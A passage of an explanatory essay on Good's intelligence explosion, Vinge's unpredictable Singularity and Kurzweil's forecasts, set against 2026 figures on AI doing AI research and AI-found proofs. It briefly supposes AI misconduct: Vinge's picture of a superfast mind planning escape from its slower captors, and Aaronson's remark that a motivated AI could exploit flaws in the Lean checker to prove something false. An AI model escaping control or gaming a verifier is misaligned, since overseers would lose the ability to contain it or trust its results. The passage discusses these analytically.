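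Davidson and Houlden nevertheless think there is about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means the amount made in a year at recent rates, through both better software and more computing power. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone would have to produce that much progress.

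These probabilities are compatible with a 50 percent chance of acceleration because replacing human researchers with far more numerous or faster machines would speed up research even if r were below 1. Progress would jump to a higher rate and then gradually slow down. Davidson and colleagues cite a figure from Epoch AI of tenfold growth per year in "effective compute", which expresses gains from both software and hardware as the amount of computing power that would have had the same effect. At that rate, three years of progress is a 1,000-fold increase, which they equate with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ten years of progress would be a ten-billionfold increase, within a factor of 100 of the trillionfold increase that they guess software could provide before it reaches its limits.

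### Three feedback loops

Good could still be right about the explosion even if r for software is below 1, because software is only one of three feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues distinguish. In the first, AI improves AI software. In the second, it also does the research behind better chips, at companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. In the third, AI and robots mine the raw materials, build the factories and produce the chips.

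They expect the loops to start in that order and add to one another, giving three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion uses only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion uses the first two, and a "full-stack" explosion uses all three.

| Type of explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
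| Software | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | Many months, to produce a stock of new chips | about 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | Years, to build chip factories | about 90% | 10²³ times |

The probability in the last row is high because robots would be able to build everything needed to make more robots. Twice as many robots could then build twice as many, so doubling the inputs would at least double the output. Any improvement in the robots' design would push r above 1. Scarce raw materials could push it below 1, but Davidson and colleagues point out that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

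They describe the probabilities as very rough, and the estimates leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow the process. The 90 percent figure is also based on less data than the 50 percent one, since no factory yet runs without people. But the argument for it is convincing if one assumes that machines can do every job involved.

The delays count against the fastest versions of Good's idea. Training a leading model takes about three months, and Davidson and colleagues think it very unlikely that machines will go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. In one scenario that they find fairly plausible, the software and chip loops are both too weak, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of progress in 2020–2024, accelerating only later as robots build more industry. Progress in that scenario would look much like Kurzweil's smooth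 curve for years.

### Thinking and experiments

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power. If a company added a million AI scientists but no chips, it might have a million ideas waiting to be tested.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A high value means that researchers who can't run more experiments can make good progress by thinking harder about which ones to run. A low value means that they need both in roughly fixed proportions. Suppose thinking and experiments start out equally important, the amount of thinking rises a hundredfold, and computing power stays the same. Under the standard formula, research then speeds up as follows:

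| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of research with 100 times the thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |

If the elasticity is 0.5, an infinite number of geniuses could at most double the pace, and there could be no software explosion without more chips, whatever the value of r.

In "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. They used data on spending and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their first model, the two replaced each other easily. Their second model took into account that the most useful experiments are close in size to the largest current models, so they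 get more expensive every year. In that model, each was of little use without the other. Data from four companies over ten years is too limited to show which model is right.

Eth and Davidson (2025) consider this objection, along with the months that training takes, in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They conclude that workarounds could allow a runaway feedback loop despite both, mainly because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. They argue that each improvement could therefore shorten the wait for the next. If so, the waits would delay an explosion but not prevent it, like the shrinking factory delays in the previous section.

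The reply works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, because those get cheaper, but it fails if they always need experiments near the size of the latest model and use every gain in efficiency to train a larger one. The two models in the 2025 study differ on this point.

Some evidence from inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggests that computing power is scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that computing power limits progress and may become a more important limit as others disappear. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for certain training experiments on them fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved about 85 percent of the freed capacity to other models. If they had run out of useful experiments, they would probably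 have left more of it idle.

According to the same report, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record that August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so the record doesn't show that agents can get more research out of the same chips.

### What OpenAI measured in 2026

The estimates of r describe what would happen if AI did all the research. In 2026 companies began to publish figures on how much of it AI already does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers the company's use of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

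In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks from OpenAI's researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. The researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the increase may come from better choices of tasks.

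Agents do far better at some kinds of work than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

The amount of work agents do has grown even faster than their success rate. In mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. The Rundown AI reports 5.7 agent workdays per researcher for October. Neither number measures progress, because an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful.

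OpenAI also asked 101 people how much the agents were worth to them. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If output is proportional to headcount, six people with agents are worth ten without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This effect is large, but much smaller than one would expect from the amount of agent activity.

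People still make most of the decisions about what to research. According to OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote up to August. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

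Outside the companies, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion about projects without a clearly defined goal. Its findings are tentative, and the researchers want to repeat the evaluation with more cases and newer models. They acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and they recruited collaborators who did not all share it.

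### A doubling of the pace at Anthropic

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee it, and how companies divide up their computing power. The first measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, much like the levels for self-driving cars.

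By August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), describes the method. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how people did them. A separate copy of Claude then rated how automated each task was. In at least 90 percent of the work, people collaborated closely with AI or gave it a larger role, but Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. Claude may not rate its own contribution impartially.

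These figures measure what AI does, but Kurzweil and Good disagree about how fast AI improves. The best evidence on that is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

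The team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports a wider spread, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and 1.4 with other companies' models included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

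AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the measurement covers only tasks with clear answers, and nobody ran a controlled experiment. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might have helped competitors. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion.

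Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone would also fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same growth rate before and after. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern and suggest that the growth rate itself changed, as Good predicted. Many experts had not expected this so soon. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

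### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Software progress itself depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, with an elasticity of 1, then software progress rises only with the square root of researchers' work, so they need to do four to nine times as much. Since faster progress also uses up the easy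 ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that the figure is now around ten. Anthropic staff have informally put it at about 12.

This is far more than the factor of 1.7 implied by OpenAI's survey. The companies may differ, and someone who would trade away 40 percent of a team may be thinking about colleagues who do things that agents can't. Still, the gap shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the true speedup of progress were 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same calculation would require researchers to do about three times as much work, and the gap would be much smaller.

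Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a simple extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year. METR's result doesn't establish this, because the pace could double whether r is above or below 1. When AI takes over more of the work each month, progress speeds up whatever r is. If r is below 1, the speedup fades once there is nothing left to automate. So far, companies have measured the rise in automation, which is weak evidence of what will happen after it is complete.

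### Many thresholds instead of one

Good's argument has a single threshold, the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine. The 2026 measurements suggest a more gradual change, as Kurzweil would expect, but also a much more uneven one.

Suppose people on a project used to spend half their time monitoring training runs and half on inference code, and agents can now do 79 percent of the first and 25 percent of the second. If the agents take no time and their failures cause no trouble, people still have to do 48 percent of the original work, so the project goes about twice as fast. Almost four-fifths of the remaining work is coding, so making the agents perfect at monitoring would raise the speedup only to 2.7 times. OpenAI expects that, in general, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

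AI can therefore be far better than people at many parts of research and still have a modest effect on the whole. The last few tasks that only people can do could hold up progress for a long time, but AI starts to affect research well before it takes over those tasks. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, equivalent to about $600,000 over 250 working days, even though agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

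Davidson and colleagues replace the threshold with a transition period. They suggest it starts when adding 1 percent more AI researchers speeds up progress a tenth as much as adding 1 percent more human researchers, and ends when it speeds up progress nine-tenths as much. They think the transition could take anything from months to decades, and that progress could be twice or a hundred times as fast by the end. Each of the three feedback loops would have its own transition, so AI could take over software research while people still built every chip factory.

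Part of Good's argument still holds. Once machines take over the last part of the research, human speed no longer limits progress, and whether progress accelerates further or slows down depends on r for software. If the last part they take over is deciding which questions to study, the change may be hard to see from outside, because high-level planning already makes up only a tiny share of what agents write.

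## Vinge's claim that the future past superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen

The returns to research effort affect how quickly machines could improve, but Vinge thought nobody could know what the world would be like afterwards. In his 1983 *Omni* column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding".

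Vinge met the problem as a novelist. He wrote that the coming change made it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that authors who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. By 1993 he thought that other science-fiction writers had also met "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future.

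In his 1993 paper, Vinge expected progress to become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, partly because the new minds would create still more intelligent ones in even less time. He compared this change to the earlier step from animals to humans. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which has to try out each variation in the real world. People can imagine what would happen and drop a bad idea before acting, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations much faster would be as large a step again. At that point, he concluded, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

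Vinge's comparison to the rise of human life gives a good reason to expect fast change, but a weaker reason to expect change that nobody can foresee. Animals don't make forecasts at all, so their failure to foresee human civilization is weak evidence that humans could not foresee what follows superhuman intelligence.

In his 2001 *Locus* interview, Vinge gave a different reason. He said the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the outcome would be "in some sense unknowable". The phrase doesn't specify which sense he meant, and he used several over the years.

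### Fast minds and different minds

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
2. A large computer network and its users together become a superhuman mind.
3. People connect so closely with computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve natural human intellect.

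Vinge called the routes through networks and close connections between people and computers "intelligence amplification", and thought they were probably much easier than pure AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people, so building on the human mind should be simpler than working out what it is and then making a machine that does the same. He wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test.

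Any route could lead to one of two kinds of mind. The first, "weak superhumanity", is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. Vinge introduced it to argue that people could not safely keep such a mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. A prisoner could spend five years planning an escape while less than three minutes passed for the captors.

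"Strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind, and Vinge admitted that it is hard to describe precisely. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. If not, speed can't make up for what dogs lack compared with people, and people might lack something that another kind of mind would have.

The distinction matters for prediction because a weakly superhuman mind would think the same kinds of thoughts as people do. With enough time, a person could follow any piece of its reasoning and might have reached the same decision. In practice nobody would have the time, since a mind running at a million times human speed would do about 57,000 years of thinking in three weeks. If the mind were strongly superhuman, even unlimited time might not be enough for a person to follow its reasoning.

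In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of the paper for the *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. He thought this world would be too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil, which are based on separate, unchanging minds that can exchange little information.

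### Where Vinge agreed with Good and Kurzweil

Vinge quoted Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine, including the condition that the machine be docile. He wrote that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Like Kurzweil, Vinge trusted the trend in computer hardware, which he called amazingly steady. He relied largely on it to predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive, and said he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030.

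Vinge can consistently use the trend up to the arrival of superhuman intelligence and reject it afterwards, because human engineers produced the trend and, in his argument, they would no longer be the ones making progress. Yudkowsky later used much the same reasoning against extending Moore's law to 2099. Vinge still made forecasts about the period after superhuman intelligence arrives. He expected faster progress, thought human extinction was possible, and guessed that an immortal mind would have to keep growing, because after a few thousand years an unchanging one would resemble a tape loop. He also thought that no government could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that someone else would take it.

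Good was likewise both reticent and confident. He wrote "Who am I to guess" and forecast that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". But he also made specific forecasts about medicine and work, so neither man treated the future as completely unforeseeable.

### Four different claims

Vinge's strongest wording is a remark that Kevin Kelly quoted and Elon University reproduces in a profile of Vinge. It says that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Elsewhere he was more cautious. His statements fit at least four claims:

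1. People can't predict a superior mind's particular actions.
2. People can't predict the results of those actions.
3. People can't predict the shape of the society that follows.
4. People can't predict anything at all about that time.

Writers on both sides often defend or attack one of these and draw conclusions about another.

The best argument that a smarter mind's particular actions can't be predicted is Yudkowsky's point that anyone who could predict every move of the chess program Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote extensively, adds that designers who want a program to play better than they do have to give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a computer's help.

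The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out all prediction. Predicting every one of Deep Blue's moves would make someone as good a player as Deep Blue, but predicting most of them would not. Even a beginner can predict a program's move when there is only one sensible way to recapture a piece. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no opponent can surprise them by playing better. The argument also applies only in areas where the other mind is superior, so a machine whose work in chemistry people couldn't predict might still play predictable chess.

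This explains why novelists met the problem first. As a young writer, Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. According to a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist has to supply the character's actual ideas and decisions, which a less intelligent author can't work out. Someone who forecasts energy use or economic growth doesn't need them. The writers' difficulty is therefore good evidence that a superhuman intelligence's particular actions can't be foreseen, but poor evidence that other features of the future can't be.

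### Knowing who will win

A weak chess player can predict that Deep Blue will win but not which moves it will make. Arbital calls this "Vingean uncertainty". As a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and surer of the final result. For example, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99 percent.

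Arbital sharpens the contrast with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a human opponent estimates the probability that Deep Blue will play each legal move. If there are twenty legal moves and the human has no idea which is best, each gets 5 percent. RandomBlue chooses its move at random using those probabilities. The human is exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but expects to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue.

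A surprising move from RandomBlue is therefore probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue is probably based on something the human missed, and the human should expect to lose sooner. Surprising moves can be informative in this way because people can't calculate a whole game of chess. They know that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at choosing moves, and they can reason from those two facts without knowing any of the moves.

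People can sometimes predict the results of a superior mind's actions. An observer can predict that a chess program will win if they know its aim, the rules, and that it is much stronger than its opponent. With a superhuman mind in the real world, people might know none of these things.

Observers who don't know what the mind wants can't infer what it will achieve, but Arbital argues that they could still infer some of its behavior. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. By the same reasoning, observers could make the limited prediction that minds with very different aims would probably all collect energy and avoid wasting it.

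Prediction is even harder when the rules are not fully known. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board, because it has no options outside the game. A mind acting in the world at large could use methods nobody had thought of, perhaps relying on facts nobody had discovered. Observers who knew its aim could still expect it to succeed, but they could not list the side effects, which may matter more than the aim to people living in the same world.

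There may also be more than one superhuman mind. When two equally strong superhuman programs play a game, a human spectator cannot predict the moves or the winner. Similarly, if many superhuman minds pursued conflicting aims, their ability would not make the outcome easier to predict, because each would work against the others.

### The 1998 symposium

When other writers first examined Vinge's idea together, they mainly discussed the shape of society. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea in 1998, because conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. Thirteen accepted. Good was invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to each commentator, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to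 use technology to overcome human limits. Eight of the commentaries reappeared in a book chapter of the same name by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

Hanson himself objected to Vinge's suggestion that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He thought this wrongly placed all minds on a single scale, where none can understand those far above it. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, but people can think abstractly, use a general language and learn from sciences that study minds of many kinds. Groups of people also understand things that no individual does. Hanson therefore expected our view of the future to fade gradually "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stop at a wall.

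This is a strong reply to the idea that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible in principle. But understanding the general nature of a mind doesn't necessarily let people predict what it will do. Economists understand a great deal about companies and still can't say which products will exist in thirty years. A superhuman mind might also produce ideas much faster than people could study them. People would then understand a shrinking share of what was going on, even if they could follow any single explanation.

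Bostrom objected that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the later world is impossible to get, not just missing today. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. Vinge's own paper is in tension with the claim, since he wrote that people initiate the Singularity and are free to set its initial conditions. Choosing those conditions would be pointless if people knew nothing about their effects.

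Bostrom then offered his own predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several independent competitors, he thought some of their behaviour would be predictable from economic reasoning. If there were only one, its values would determine what the world became, and its creators would choose those values. Forecasters could then make a short list of the values that influential people are likely to hold, and work out what a world built around each would contain. He conceded that people might still be unable to imagine what living there would be like.

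The argument about values works only if the creators give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom noted that a serious mistake could prevent this. Vinge had already argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. If he was right, the builders' values would be a poor guide to the future. Even then, Bostrom's method gives conditional forecasts, such as "if machines have these goals, the world will look like this", which are more useful than no forecast.

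Vinge's claim is strongest against the models people use to forecast society, which assume minds that can't be copied, live for a limited time and communicate slowly. If an employer could copy the best worker a million times, wages would not follow past patterns, because the causes of those patterns would have changed. Yudkowsky used this argument, known as the Lucas critique, against extending Moore's law. But some reasoning about causes might still work. Hanson starts from this change in his model of an economy run by copied minds and derives consequences from it. His conclusions may be wrong, but an economist can say which of his assumptions would have to be false.

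The claim about society is therefore partly right. People can predict some broad features from stated assumptions, but those assumptions are very uncertain, and forecasts of institutions, customs or politics deserve little confidence. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another commentator, made a similar distinction. He doubted that anyone could say much about future social and political institutions, since this is hard even for existing societies.

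### Limits that apply to every mind

Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that people can't predict anything at all. To predict something, he argued, is to give some outcomes a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to expect it. By this definition, a forecaster who can rule out even a few possibilities about a world with superhuman minds has predicted something.

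Physics and mathematics rule out many things, even for a superhuman mind. Nielsen's examples include signals that travel faster than light, which would allow messages to the past, and devices that copy an unknown quantum state. Researchers have also proved that no ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently solve Succinct Circuit Value, a problem in computer science.

Chaos also limits prediction. AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term effects of AI, uses the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. After twelve bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million, to the size of the disks. Measuring the ball a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by fewer than nine bounces. So even a superhuman mind would be unable to foresee many things, including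 some results of its own actions, but this limit doesn't make the future any clearer to people.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the email discussion, added that even insects predict people better than the comparison suggests. A butterfly doesn't know what a person is thinking, but its instincts treat people as large animals to avoid, and this simple model is useful because some people catch butterflies. People might likewise predict a few facts about superhuman minds that matter for human beings, while missing nearly everything else.

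In his responses to the commentators, Vinge softened his position and reduced it to two points. Superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also explained that he had used "singularity" to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary, which is a much weaker claim than saying that no description is possible.

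He still leaned towards the stronger claim, but he called this an intuition and admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He conceded that some of his points rested on guesses about what superhuman minds would be like. He had also come to find a less extreme picture plausible. The conscious part of a person's mind is probably a small fraction of the whole, and the same could be true of a superhuman. Its conscious part might be not much deeper than a person, but with extraordinarily good intuition supplied by a vast unconscious system. People could perhaps understand what such a being wanted without understanding how it reached its answers.

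Hanson wrote on 7 September that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and he turned to how fast the change would come. By the middle of the month he had also given up on the question of speed, and had decided that Vinge seemed to mean little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

That is somewhat unfair, since "qualitatively less understandable" is more specific than "big". But Hanson identified a real problem with retreating to the mild claim. It is credible because it excludes so little, and several of the critics could have accepted it without changing their minds about anything. The dramatic claim, that nobody can know anything, made the idea famous, but nobody in the symposium managed to defend it. Hanson and Sandberg both complained that it stops people from thinking about the period, and Vinge agreed at least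 that they should think about it. He wrote that speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be slow.

### Kurzweil and the black hole

Kurzweil once had the same difficulty as Vinge. In the 2001 essay, he recalls that his first book, written in the 1980s, ended with the arrival of machines more intelligent than people because he found it hard to see further. After thinking about it for twenty more years, he believed that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity.

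In the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that people can have real insights into the Singularity without having lived through it. He compares this to how physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes by reasoning, although nobody has been inside one or can see past its event horizon. He acknowledges that the gap in intelligence is large. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second and the civilization of 2099 at 10⁶⁰, and asks how people could imagine what that civilization will be capable of thinking.

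The reply refutes the claim that people can't predict anything at all, since one example of sound reasoning about something unobservable is enough to show that people can sometimes know about things they can't observe. It doesn't refute the claim about particular actions, which Kurzweil seems to concede in his question about 2099.

Whether Kurzweil's reply helps us predict the shape of society depends on how well his analogy with black holes holds. Physicists can reason about black holes because general relativity is a precise theory that they have tested in many places where they can make measurements. No theory of minds has a comparable record, and none has been tested on minds more powerful than a human's. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is not such a theory, because it describes the price of computing, not what anyone does with it.

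Kurzweil and Vinge also compare the Singularity to different parts of a black hole. Kurzweil writes about the event horizon, where general relativity still works. A traveller falling through the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special, which suits his view that people who merge with their machines will experience no break. Vinge's column referred to the knotted space-time at the centre, where general relativity stops giving sensible answers. The analogy can't settle their disagreement, because a black hole has both a boundary beyond which theory still works and a place where it fails.

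Kurzweil's more specific forecasts rest on his expectation that people will merge with their technology. He wrote in 2001 that superhuman minds would appear to be "transcendent servants" to people who chose to remain unenhanced, meeting all those people's needs with only a trivial part of their own capacity.

This assumes much of what is in dispute. If a service takes very few resources, powerful minds can easily provide it, but that doesn't show that they will want to. Vinge described a similar world in 1993, in which people become their own successors and those who stay behind are treated kindly. He presented it as what we might ask for if we could have our most extravagant hopes. Kurzweil turned the same picture into a prediction without adding much evidence about motives.

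A merger might make the assumption more reasonable, because the most powerful minds would start out with human values and memories. Vinge had hoped for this too, but was disappointed when he thought it through. He worried that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", since evolution has made people deadly competitors, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign. He also asked what fellow-feeling a mind could have with the person it once was, after it had grown for long enough.

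Even if such minds remain human in the sense that they descend from people, as Kurzweil could answer, calling them human would not help us predict their behaviour. People descend from fish, and nobody could work out from this how people would treat fish.

### A proof that nobody foresaw

A November 2026 result on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a small test of how far people can follow work they could not have produced or predicted. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009. They wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data while reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer.

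They had reduced this to a question about polynomials, which are sums of products of variables. Here each variable is a bit, either 0 or 1, and the polynomial's value always lies between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the change in the value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

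Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is only 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture was that some bit always has a fairly large influence, at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. Here v is the variance of the value and d is the largest number of bits multiplied together.

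If this is true, an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one on most random inputs. The quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind. The ordinary computer repeatedly reads the most influential remaining bit until the polynomial's value hardly depends on the unread bits. It never needs exponentially more readings than the quantum computer.

Physical Superintelligence, the startup behind the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, ran a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, accepted it. Four specialists who had settled a special case in August then read the proof and wrote an exposition for other researchers. Two days after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*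 that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. He had not yet understood it himself, but believed it because of the Lean check and the experts.

The case resembles the chess example. Aaronson and Ambainis had predicted the result seventeen years earlier, but nobody could have predicted the steps, since predicting them would have meant having the proof. The case also shows more clearly than chess does that checking an idea is often much easier than finding it, so people who can't foresee what a more capable mind will produce may still be able to judge it, and even learn from it.

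But the system was not far beyond people. Its proof builds on ideas from several human mathematicians, and Aaronson thinks it very likely that people would have found a proof given some more years. The system is closer to what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, or to an excellent colleague who works fast. It provides little evidence about a mind as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

A result from later the same month shows that a computer can check a proof long before people understand why it works. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open question about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will probably take years to reconstruct the ideas, and wonders how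 many more such results will arrive in the meantime.

Checking a result is also only as reliable as the program that does it. Aaronson notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed a retraction so far, but he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit flaws in Lean to prove something false. He wants people to fix those flaws urgently. Mathematics is the easiest case, because everyone agrees on what counts as a proof. If a superhuman mind proposed a new way to run an economy, no program could check the proposal line by line and confirm that it would work.

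## How the three men's forecasts compare with events

Vinge doubted that anyone could predict what would follow superhuman intelligence, but like Good and Kurzweil he was willing to say when it would arrive. Good made the first of these forecasts, writing in the 1962 chapter that "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978". "All this" included machines that design better machines and an explosive development of science. He imagined that an American and a Russian machine might confer by satellite and decide to merge, which he called a possible route to world government. He offered the date "for what it is worth" and admitted that his expectations might be wrong.

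In 1965, three years after guessing 1978, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". The 1978 guess was wrong. The 1965 forecast is harder to score, because a probable event can still fail to happen. But the century ended with nothing close to such a machine, so Good probably underestimated how hard it would be to build. This doesn't count against his argument for an intelligence explosion, which concerns what happens after someone builds the machine.

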